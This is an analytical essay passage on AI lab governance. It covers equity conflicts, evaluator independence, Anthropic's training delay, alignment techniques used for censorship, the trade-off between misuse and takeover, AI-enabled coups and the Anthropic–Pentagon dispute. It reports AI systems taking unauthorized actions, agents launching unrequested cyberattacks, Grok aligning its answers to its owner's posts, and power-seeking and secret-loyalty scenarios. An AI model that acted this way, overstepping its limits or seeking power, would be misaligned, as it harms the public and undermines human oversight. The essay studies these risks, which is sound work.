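In the comments, a critic asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable accepting shares in the company. The critic thought people who evaluate an AI model should make sure they won't lose huge sums if they find that further training is unsafe. For example, an evaluator with $2 million in shares would lose $500,000 by reporting a danger serious enough to cut the share price by a quarter.

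One Anthropic employee replied that their equity hardly affected their decisions. They weren't sure they had ever thought about it when arguing internally for something that would cost the company money. They believed that their friends, their secure and prestigious job, and the pleasure of having inside information biased them much more. They had also made a legally binding pledge to give half their equity to charity, and expected to donate most of the rest.

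Another commenter pointed out that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee accepted this and said that outsiders were entitled not to believe them. The employee's pledge helps less than it seems to, because someone who badly wants to fund good causes also has a reason to want the share price to rise. The employee could well be right that social pressure is the bigger influence, but then Anthropic has to deal with both social pressure and financial incentives. One commenter drew roughly that conclusion, and recommended refusing the shares and making an explicit plan to resist the influence of colleagues.

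The critic's best argument was that people are so bad at measuring AI risk that the evidence will rarely show clearly when they are trading human survival for money. Hardly anyone would knowingly make that trade, but when the evidence is ambiguous, honourable people can talk themselves into the convenient interpretation.

Carlsmith agreed that the conflict of interest was real, but the equity was worth enough that he wouldn't turn it down casually. He could donate the money or use it to fund his own projects, and he also cared about his family and his own security. He was unsure what the general rule should be. If only safety staff refused equity, they would earn much less than colleagues who work on capabilities, and fewer good researchers might choose safety. He mentioned that companies could avoid this by paying safety staff the same total in cash, but he didn't settle on that option.

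He decided to accept the equity, assuming he stayed long enough to receive it. He said he might give it up later if his view of the costs and benefits, his influence at the company, or the wider situation in AI changed.

That was an honest answer, but it leaves the decision with the person who has the conflict. Apollo Research's rule against such conflicts among its evaluators doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of their own fairness. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic likewise says that independent evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they are evaluating. If shares can bias an outside evaluator, they can bias an employee who does similar work. Anthropic could start by paying cash instead of shares to the few people whose judgement can delay a model.

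One commenter saw an advantage in letting safety staff own shares. When they ask colleagues to accept a delay, they can say they will lose money too. This could make them more persuasive inside the company, but outsiders would probably still trust someone without shares more.

### Responsible employees in an irresponsible company

Even if every employee were fair-minded, the company might not be. *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* starts with a company that cares only about money and must choose between a 10% chance of destroying the world and the certain loss of 20% of its market share. The company can't lose more than everything it has, so the end of the world is no worse for it than bankruptcy. It would therefore take the gamble, in which it loses 10% of its value on average, even if all its employees would rather lose the market share.

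The essay suggests several ways this could happen without anyone planning it. An OpenAI employee replied with their view of which ones occur there.

| Mechanism | How it works | The OpenAI employee's view |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to shareholders | Managers feel obliged to serve the owners' financial interests | Didn't discuss it |
| Selective hiring | The company ends up with people who think the risk is low, or who don't speak up | Very real: many worried people refuse to join, and others leave, partly from stress |
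| Replacing dissenters | Anyone who refuses can expect a more willing replacement, so refusing seems pointless | The company rarely, if ever, fires people for worrying about extinction, but staff do say that others would do the work anyway |
| Dividing up information | Each team knows part of the evidence, and nobody puts it together | Probably not a big reason so far |
| Promotions and budgets | Rewards go to work that obviously helps the company | Real: alignment projects get much more support if they improve capabilities or prevent an embarrassing failure |

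Selective hiring can mislead a whole company even if nobody lies. Suppose the true risk is 10% and people's estimates are spread evenly between zero and 20%, so they are right on average. If only people who put the risk below 5% will take the job, the average estimate among the staff will be 2.5%. They could discuss the risk openly every day and still be reassured by how many intelligent colleagues agree with them.

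Anthropic doesn't fit this example well, since Carlsmith's estimate was far from low. It may instead select for people who believe the world is better off with Anthropic in it. That is hard to judge, and people who overestimate the company's benefits are more likely to apply than people who underestimate them. One commenter worried that employees at so many AI companies think their own company would use power better than its replacement would. If OpenAI's staff think OpenAI would use power better than Anthropic, and Anthropic's staff think the opposite, at least one group is wrong.

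Replacing dissenters works because employees decide separately. If one engineer refuses to work on a dangerous model and the company takes a month to find someone else, the refusal delays the work by a month. If all the engineers refused together, the project might stop, but each of them can count on causing only a month's delay. The essay still advises people to refuse work they object to, because replacements take time to find and are usually less skilled.

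This undermines the idea that good hiring is enough, though it doesn't prove that any particular company is irresponsible. The essay says that its list shows what is possible and that other forces push companies towards good behaviour. But the argument from trustworthiness needs a careful organisation, and careful employees don't guarantee one. If Anthropic hired only people as candid as Carlsmith, it would still have shareholders and competitors, and its managers would still decide whose projects got computing power.

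A trustworthy organisation does not necessarily have the skills to build AGI safely. *Carefully bootstrapped alignment is organizationally hard* recounts a conversation with someone who considered Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong, adequate for this. The author replied that Lightcone was not a high-reliability organisation. The other person had apparently been ranking organisations by how trustworthy they were in general.

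Safety researchers can do some good inside a company they don't trust. In a discussion of whether a careers website should advertise jobs at AI companies, one person argued that even a safety researcher with no real influence could keep track of what the company was doing, talk to capabilities researchers over lunch and make them more worried, and leave a record of ignored warnings. They could also blow the whistle on reckless behaviour, which an outsider can't do. A critic of the companies agreed that whistleblowing mattered most, but asked when these researchers would actually do it.

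### Jacob Coxon resigns

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic researching pretraining, the first stage of training a language model. He did not allege any hidden wrongdoing, but the blogger paddo, in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), quotes him as writing that "neither company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards superintelligence. His posts received 169 million views within five days.

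Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and left two months before he would have received any equity. This makes his warning more believable, since he no longer stood to gain from raising Anthropic's value. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had criticised OpenAI too.

He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he worried that the pressure to race would later force it to cut corners. He also thought that people there were sometimes too paranoid about OpenAI or China and used this to justify pushing ahead. So his resignation is weak evidence that Anthropic had broken any promise, but better evidence of how the inevitability argument affects people who hear it at work every day.

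Stanciuc reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) that Coxon's colleague Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. According to paddo, Amodei said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him".

Few companies would be this candid about a departing critic, and honesty is one of the integrity norms. The replies also suggest a coordination problem, since an employee, the head of alignment science and the chief executive could largely agree about the danger while the company continued to build more capable models. It is unlikely, given the replies, that Anthropic was hiding the danger from its own leaders.

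Coxon and Carlsmith both seem to have acted on their stated beliefs, as Habryka's definition of integrity requires, but Coxon left Anthropic and Carlsmith joined it despite their similar beliefs about the danger. They differed mainly on whether a worried person does more good inside the company. Coxon reached a huge audience by leaving, but he probably needed to have worked there to do so, and few who resign after him will get as much attention. Each such departure also leaves the remaining staff slightly less worried on average.

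### Amodei announces a delay

Anthropic had already slowed down once that summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and that teams had to meet security criteria before returning to their old work. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that this was a good first step, but the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and not just ad hoc decisions.

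Less than a week after Coxon resigned, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which argued that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He worried that AI had begun to speed up AI research, and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks nobody asked for. He thought companies could greatly reduce the risk if they gained even an extra year or two and used it to work on alignment.

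On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay was mainly to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers anyone would need to copy it. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, in a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Constantin reports in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (2026) that Anthropic also moved more than 100 staff to safety work.

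He also announced that for 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Anthropic calls this waiting period an experiment. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated what these measures would achieve, and *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's median results.

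| Measure | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to pretraining | Dangerous capabilities arrive 2 to 3 days later |
| 14-day wait, kept up while AI progress accelerates | AI fully automates AI research about 2 weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about 4 weeks later |
| 60- to 90-day wait, required by law | The same milestones arrive about 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months later |

A six-week delay has such a small effect because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep finding better methods, which will be ready when pretraining starts. Lifland thinks the forecasting model slightly underestimates the delay. Waiting periods have a similar weakness, since researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's forecasting model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* and found that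 a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days.

If each month of delay raised the chance of success by 0.3 percentage points, as in the invented example for RLHF, two or three days would add only about 0.02 to 0.03 points, and the 37 days would add nearly 0.4. Both delays are far shorter than the year or two that Amodei hoped for in September.

Olle Häggström, who wants AI development to stop, compares it to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He first read Amodei's September essay as a proposal to slow to about 50 km/h, but in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) he revises that figure to 85.

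These criticisms are fair if the aim was to slow AI down, but Amodei gave the pretraining delay a different main purpose. A six-week delay could be worthwhile if it stops someone from stealing the next model or makes the model less likely to deceive people. The forecast leaves out those benefits, which outsiders also can't easily check. In January, people may be able to tell whether Anthropic waited, but to know whether the model met the "higher standard" of alignment and security, they would need to see the standard and the results.

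The delay is some evidence of integrity, because Amodei says US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so losing six weeks would be a real sacrifice. But Anthropic's shares, which now trade publicly, rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. One morning's trading proves little about anyone's motives, but it suggests the delay was not the crippling sacrifice Carlsmith had doubted the company would make. Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense was a different kind of test, because the pressure came from a government.

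### Checks that don't rely on character

In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed embedded assessments, and Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting embedded evaluators. These are outsiders who work inside the company with roughly the access of an employee. They can watch a model during training and talk to the staff, so they don't have to rely on what the company chooses to show them. This arrangement is close to the small group of examiners Habryka recommended.

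Anthropic began with METR. Six METR evaluators moved in that October, and Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, as Boero reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But it can remove confidential details. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers move faster. As with Conjecture's secrets, outsiders can't tell how much of this was caution and how much was commercial interest. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe the kinds of evidence missing.

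The evaluators have also publicly disagreed with Anthropic. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the models the company had on 15 July posed a low risk of automating AI research and causing a catastrophe. But METR considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders would have had little chance of discovering this themselves.

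In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), SE Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges says METR would probably have to withdraw under the standards for financial auditors. Stricter rules might exclude many people who know enough to do the work, but METR could at least avoid assigning evaluators to companies where they have close friends.

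Anthropic is bringing in other evaluators too, including the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic admits that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them. Funding matters because an evaluator that depends on the company for money has the same problem as an employee with shares. AI companies could pay into a common fund, and someone else could choose the evaluators.

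Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. David Karpf, who studies the writings of technology executives, points out that banks listen to those supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) concludes that the AI industry can't restrain itself, and notes that Amodei's worries didn't lead him to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. An evaluator without legal powers can tell the public that a model is dangerous but can't stop the company from releasing it.

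Amodei's legislative proposals would partly fix this. Frontier companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and admit embedded evaluators. The government could block a dangerous model's release and its use inside the company. Lifland expects bitter disputes over such decisions because the science of measuring AI risk is so poor, but would still rather give the government this power than trust companies to weigh the public's safety against their own interests.

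## Alignment methods as tools of censorship and control

A government with power over AI companies can use that power for purposes other than safety. It might order a company to make its models refuse questions about a massacre, and the company could obey with the same methods it uses to stop a model from helping terrorists. A company's owner could give the same order for private reasons. More careful researchers wouldn't prevent the harm in either case.

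### Why the same method works for a censor

In RLHF, the reward model learns whatever the people comparing answers prefer, whether or not they have a good reason. Suppose reviewers see two replies to a request for a bomb recipe, and 95% choose the refusal. The reward model learns to score the refusal about 2.9 points higher. If a ministry has reviewers choose refusals just as often for questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre, the reward model learns to score those refusals higher by the same amount, and training pushes the language model towards them just as hard.

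Whether the resulting model counts as aligned depends on whose intentions matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines misalignment as a tendency to conflict with the intentions of developers, users, particular communities or society, depending on the context. A chatbot that hides a massacre on its developer's orders is aligned with the developer and misaligned with most of its users. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) classes such cases as "malicious use", meaning bad behaviour that results from powerful or malicious people using AI for their own ends.

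Ball and Hackemann argue that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a "censor's toolkit". Their paper won the award for outstanding position paper at ICML (2026), a leading machine learning conference. They worry about censorship, which makes information unavailable, and about manipulation, which distorts facts or slants answers. Societies disagree about where free speech ends, so Ball and Hackemann count a use as clear misuse only if it violates internationally recognised human rights, or if it serves a few powerful people at the expense of billions of users who can't see or challenge the decision. The human rights test is firmer, because hardly any users can see how a company shaped its chatbot, and a strict reader could therefore apply the second test to much ordinary product design.

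### Where a censor can intervene

Ball and Hackemann match three stages of building a model to ways of misusing them.

| Stage | Use for safety | Use for censorship or manipulation | What it takes | How deep the change goes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering the training data | Removing adult or unsafe text | Removing historical events or political views | Huge computing power and access to the whole training process | Fundamental: the model never learns the material |
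| Training after the first stage, such as RLHF | Teaching the model to refuse dangerous requests | Rewarding one ideology and refusing to discuss others | Access to the model's weights and moderate to high computing power | Persistent, but further training can undo it |
| Controls on the running model | Hidden instructions, and filters that block harmful answers | Instructions to favour someone's opinions, and filters that block criticism | Little money or expertise | Superficial, but quick to change |

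Most of their cases come from China, where rules in force since August 2023 require AI-generated content to align with "socialist core values". According to press reports they cite, Chinese companies filter training data with lists of forbidden keywords. The internet regulator also reportedly makes each company prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether its model gives "safe" answers, and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. A safety team would build a very similar set of prompts about weapons and crime.

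Journalists also watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had checked the finished text. Hackemann points out in *The other side of AI safety* (LMU, 2026) that a model that refuses a question may well know the answer. Users often can't tell whether a model is withholding an answer or doesn't have one.

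Censorship can also spread to companies that never chose it. Some Western models give censored answers when people write to them in Simplified Chinese, because the Chinese government has shaped so much of the text available for training. A company that wants to sell in a country with strict censorship may also apply that country's rules to all its users, because maintaining separate versions costs money.

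These cases show that people already use such methods to censor models. They are weaker evidence that alignment research made the censorship much worse. Censors used keyword lists before chatbots existed, and a government can simply ban a model, as Ball and Hackemann acknowledge. Alignment research has probably helped censors most in the middle stage, because a model trained on written guidelines can apply them to questions nobody anticipated, including reworded ones that a keyword list misses.

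Better safeguards also help censors. Companies work hard to prevent jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's restrictions. Ball and Hackemann discuss the view that jailbreaks are a kind of "freedom insurance", like the private networks people use to evade internet censorship. If researchers found a way to stop all jailbreaks, people could no longer trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a bomb, but they also couldn't get a censored chatbot to discuss Tiananmen.

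### Grok and its owner's opinions

Ball and Hackemann's main example of a private company is xAI. Elon Musk announced that he would "fix" Grok answers he disagreed with. Grok's tone soon changed, apparently because xAI had edited its system prompt, the hidden instructions a model receives before each conversation. After xAI instructed Grok to be more "politically incorrect", it gave answers that praised Hitler.

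In July 2025, the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked the newly released Grok 4 about Israel and Palestine, and 54 of the 64 citations it gave concerned Musk's views, according to MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025). The news site TechCrunch found the same behaviour on several other controversial topics.

In *Grok*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) describes asking the model for a one-word answer on which side it supported in the Israel-Palestine conflict. It searched for Elon Musk's posts and replied "Israel". Another user saw it search for Grok's earlier statements and reply "Palestine". Willison found nothing about Musk in the system prompt, which included an instruction to look for sources representing all sides. When he asked whom "one" should support instead of whom "you" support, the model ran several searches and wrote a long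 comparison of the arguments. He guessed that the model, when asked for its own opinion, looked up Musk's because Musk owns xAI.

xAI gave nearly the same explanation on 15 July. The model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said so that it could align itself with the company. xAI added an instruction that answers must come from "independent analysis" and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. It also called the behaviour contrary to its desired policy and promised to fix the underlying model, as The Decoder (2025) reports.

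This explanation is believable because it fits Willison's experiment with the wording. If it's right, Grok's deference to Musk was an alignment failure that happened to favour the owner. But one added sentence fixed it, and a company that wanted its model to follow the owner's opinions could just as easily add a sentence telling it to.

The source of a political slant is often much harder to find. In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio led by Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, published a study in which it asked two models to name one candidate in each of nearly 500 US midterm races. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97%, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*. OpenAI objected that the study used the developer interface, while ChatGPT itself declines to recommend a candidate.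 Parikh replied that simple prompts had got round those refusals in the consumer apps, with largely similar results.

Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok refused to choose in 27 of 30 cases when it had no web access. Much of its slant therefore seems to come from what it looks up. The researchers also found signs that some of Grok's requests contained extra instructions they couldn't see. None of this shows that anyone at either company chose the slant. An outsider who sees only the answers can measure a bias but can't tell whether it is deliberate.

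### Ball and Hackemann's safeguards

Partly for that reason, Ball and Hackemann want companies to disclose their alignment policies, methods and data, at least to independent auditors. Disclosure won't work if the state is the censor or the company is beyond the reach of the law, so they also want standard tests for suppressed information and political bias that don't need the developer's cooperation. Existing tests tend to cover only one country, a few topics or the difference between left and right.

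They would also protect competition, because knowing that a model is biased is of little use to someone with no alternative. This is good advice for democracies, but it helps less in a country that blocks foreign models, where people may have a dozen chatbots to choose from and get the same refusal from all of them.

Finally, they ask users to be more critical and researchers to be more honest about how others could misuse their work. They don't want alignment research to stop, citing suicides linked to badly aligned chatbots, the help an unprotected model could give criminals, and the greater damage misaligned systems could do as they act more independently. These are good reasons, and censors could still use every method already published if it did stop.

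### The trade-off between takeover and misuse

More capable AI could help a bad principal do far more than hide facts. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that AGI could lead to a catastrophe for humanity whether or not developers succeed in aligning it. By AGI they mean AI agents that are much better than people at virtually all intellectual work.

A misaligned AGI has goals its designers didn't want. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so a system capable of dominating humanity would have a reason to do it. An aligned AGI does what some group of people wants, and that group could use it to dominate everyone else. They couldn't do this with a misaligned AGI, because it wouldn't reliably carry out their plan. Alignment therefore reduces the danger of a takeover by AI and makes a takeover by people more feasible.

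The philosopher Simon Friederich had made the argument about misuse earlier. In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (2023), he suggests that democracies, if they allow AGI at all, might develop a "symbiotic" kind that isn't aligned with anybody. One of his analogies for it is a constitutional court. According to the philosopher Kirk-Giannini, Yum concluded in 2024 that aligning AI would probably make people less safe overall. Yum had criticised Kirk-Giannini's own safety proposal.

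Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung answer objections to both halves of the argument. One objection is that an AGI might have little use for extreme power, because seizing it takes a lot of effort and more specialised methods may serve its goal better. They reply that a vastly superior system might need little effort, and that it could pursue power alongside those methods, just as people drink water to stay alive and also look after their health in other ways. Extreme power would also be more useful for an open-ended goal like "maximise pleasure" than for a limited one like "have fun tonight".

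Another objection is that an AGI might act on a collection of learned habits instead of consistently pursuing one goal. The two philosophers answer that those habits could include seeking power if power was useful during training, and that any system worth calling AGI will probably be able to plan. These replies make a takeover credible, which is all the philosophers claim.

The best objection to the misuse argument is that an AGI could be aligned with everyone whose interests matter morally, and so serve no group at others' expense. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accept this possibility, so they don't think alignment leads to misuse by definition. But in practice, someone could use the same techniques to retrain the system for a smaller group. A very capable AGI might resist, but many safety researchers want AI that accepts correction, and a new principal could also redirect such a system.

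Whether alignment is still worth pursuing depends on the sizes of the two risks. If a is the chance that AGI is aligned, t is the chance of catastrophe if it isn't, and m is the chance of catastrophe if it is, then

chance of catastrophe = (1 − a) × t + a × m

Suppose that t is 50% and m is 10%. Raising a from 50% to 90% cuts the chance of catastrophe from 30% to 14%. If m were 60%, the same increase in a would raise the chance from 55% to 59%. These numbers are invented, but they show why someone can accept the trade-off and still support alignment research, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do. Measures against misuse also become more valuable as alignment improves. In the first example, halving m removes 2.5 percentage points of risk when a is 50% and 4.5 when a is 90%.

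### Which methods make misuse easier

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung don't think all safety methods carry the same risk.

| Method | What it does | Their view of its effect on misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback, including RLHF | Trains a model towards answers that people or another model prefer | Probably increases it, because a more helpful model also helps people with dangerous aims, and designers can install any preferences they like |
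| Representation engineering | Changes behaviour by inserting patterns into a model's internal activity, for example ones linked to honesty | Probably increases it, since the same method can make a model dishonest |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unusual or hostile | May not increase it, because it doesn't choose the behaviour |
| AI control | Monitors and restricts a system so that it can do less harm even if it is misaligned | Promising, but hard to apply without other drawbacks |

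Anyone who can use a chatbot can try a jailbreak, but representation engineering requires access to the model's internals. When a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can get that access.

Some developers of these methods have acknowledged the problem. In constitutional AI, Anthropic's variation on RLHF, a model gives feedback based on written principles. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung quote its creators' warning that this could make it "easier to train pernicious systems". A developer who wants different behaviour can edit the principles instead of hiring reviewers and collecting new comparisons.

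Their favourable view of robustness holds mainly when the danger comes from users. If the developer is a censor, a robust model keeps censoring whatever users say to it. They acknowledge in a footnote that perfect robustness could do indirect harm if someone chose the goals badly at the start, but Ball and Hackemann's cases suggest that this problem deserves fuller discussion.

### A dual-use assessment in every paper

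Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung propose that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of dual-use risks, stating whether the technique makes irresponsible or malicious people more likely to misuse AI. They also want safety tests to cover misuse by a model's designers and anyone who steals it, as well as by its users.

This would take very little effort, but experience with similar statements is discouraging. Ball and Hackemann cite an analysis of the impact statements in papers at a major 2020 conference, which found that most were superficial and focused on the benefits. They also note that ICML's guidelines let authors use a stock sentence when the consequences of their work are well established. Authors trying to finish a paper will usually use that sentence.

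Specific questions would probably produce better answers. Authors could say who gets to choose the behaviour their method installs, what resources it would take to install a harmful one, whether users could notice, and how hard it would be to undo. For a new way of preventing jailbreaks, an honest answer might be that it protects a censor's restrictions as well as a safety team's. These questions would be more useful in a grant application, before anyone has done the work.

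### The bad principal problem

*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) had already described the "bad principal problem" as one of four ways in which alignment work can backfire. If the principal wants to misuse a system, better alignment makes the system more helpful to them. It also lowers the risk that the system will cause an accident or turn on its owner, a risk that gives even a dictator reason to avoid using it.

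If alignment means making a model do what its developer intends, its effect on misuse depends on the developer's intentions. Alignment reduces misuse when a well-meaning developer's model refuses a malicious user, but increases it when the developer has bad intentions. Much also depends on what the developer trains the model to do. OpenAI had trained an early version of GPT-4 only to be helpful, and when a tester posed as an opponent of AI, it suggested assassinating leaders in the field and named them. OpenAI trained it further before release.

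Guest and colleagues recommend keeping powerful aligned systems away from malicious people. Governments could license developers, control access to large computing clusters, and punish misuse. Companies could protect their models' weights, because someone with a language model's weights can remove most of its safety training for a few hundred dollars. Companies that keep the weights private can still let the public use the model through a website.

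These remedies conflict to some extent with Ball and Hackemann's wish for many competing models. Having fewer developers reduces the number of possible bad principals but gives each one more power, and Guest and colleagues acknowledge that limits on computing could concentrate power. Their approach works best if the government issuing the licences is trustworthy, since licensing otherwise gives the worst principal control over all the others.

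### How a small group could seize power

People who want to overthrow a government normally need many others to cooperate, including soldiers, officials and technicians. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this need, even in established democracies, and describes three ways this might happen. A head of state or military commander could replace staff with AI systems that obey only them. The leaders of an AI project could give its systems secret loyalties and wait for the armed forces to adopt them. Or a few officials or executives could keep the best AI to themselves and use its skill at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design to gain power until nobody could stop them.

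Replacing people with AI could make a coup easier because fewer people would have to cooperate. Suppose that a coup needs 100 people to follow illegal orders, and each has a 95% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If AI does most of the work and the plotters need only three people, the chance rises to about 86%. Real soldiers watch what their colleagues do, so people who would have refused on their own may join a coup that looks likely to succeed. But they can still refuse, and an AI system trained to obey its commander might not.

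Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI developers write and enforce rules against helping with a coup, and share their most capable systems with several independent groups. They also say governments should set principles for their own use of advanced AI and supervise the leading projects more closely. Like Kwon and colleagues, they recommend audits for secret loyalties and want governments to buy from more than one supplier.

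Anthropic has adopted a rule of this kind. The constitution that describes how its model Claude should behave, quoted in *Constitutional adapters* (2026), counts an illegitimate seizure of power with AI among the most catastrophic outcomes. Unusually for a company, Anthropic explicitly includes a seizure by itself or its employees. But whoever controls the training could remove the rule, so people outside the group it is meant to restrain need to protect it. A model may also find it hard to tell whether an order is legal, especially if the person giving the order controls what the model can see.

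A coup could also increase the danger of losing control to AI. In the online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one participant argued that plotters would have to rely on AI to seize power and couldn't easily have people oversee it, so a misaligned system could take power for itself. If that's right, the trade-off between AI takeover and misuse is less simple than in the formula, because misuse can cause an AI takeover.

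### What a safety organisation can do

A safety organisation can choose topics that a bad principal would gain less from. Tests for hidden political bias are a good example, since they mostly help people outside the company that built the model. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest a research programme of this kind, "worst-case AI safety", which would try to prevent a takeover without giving anyone finer control over what AI does. It deserves more attention, but nobody knows whether such methods would be enough alone. If they weren't, and every careful researcher had given up alignment work, the people left doing it would be those who worried least about misuse.

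The organisation can also limit its partners. Guest and colleagues suggest sharing some dual-use findings only with groups that work to reduce AI risks, perhaps through national AI safety institutes. This could protect a new method that is hard to discover, but it is too late for RLHF, which Christiano and colleagues published in 2017. A national institute also belongs to a government, and a later government might have different intentions.

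Pressing for better governance looks more promising because it often avoids the trade-off. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that slowing the race between companies, requiring outside risk assessments and making developers liable for harm would reduce the risks of both takeover and misuse, or at least wouldn't reduce one by increasing the other. Some governance measures do involve the trade-off. Public money for alignment research can increase the danger of misuse, and publishing a model's weights spreads power more widely but also gives malicious people access.

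Research nonprofits usually can't impose limits on how alignment methods are used, though they can supply the tests and audits that regulators would need. An AI company has more direct influence because it decides who may use its models and for what. It can refuse to sell to a government, or sell with limits on military use and surveillance, as Anthropic did with the US Department of Defense. Such limits protect people only if the company keeps to them when the customer objects.

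## Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense

In February 2026, the US Department of Defense demanded that Anthropic drop its remaining limits on what the military could do with Claude. Anthropic kept two of them, and the government tried to cut the company off from federal agencies and defence contractors. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest account of the dispute, and most of the facts it sets out are undisputed.

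### The demand and the refusal

US intelligence and defence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the government now calls the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers was looser than its commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it had always ruled out the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which Claude could choose a target and launch a strike by itself.

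That autumn, the department asked for a new term that would make Claude available "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but not these two. It thought Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very grave. On surveillance, it argued that AI makes things possible that existing law "was not written to address". Suppose an analyst needs five minutes to read one person's public posts. Reading a million people's posts would take more than 40 years of full-time work, so lawmakers had little reason to forbid it, but an AI system might do it in days.

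On 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company three days to accept the new term. If it refused, he would designate it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Lin noted that using the Act would have meant treating Anthropic as essential to national security, while the label meant treating it as a threat.

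Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company. Anthropic received formal notice of the designation on 4 March. That same morning Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, emailed him about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." Michael had just written the memo calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat.

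### What the rivals did

OpenAI made its own deal with the department within hours of the government's action, according to *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (Huamani, 2026). In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei reportedly dismissed the deal's "safety layer" as "safety theater".

Hegseth had ordered in January that every contract for AI services must allow "any lawful use", so the rivals' newer contracts presumably do. Outsiders have had difficulty checking the details. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept sued to obtain records of the military's relationship with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI.

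By June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). In September, it was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026).

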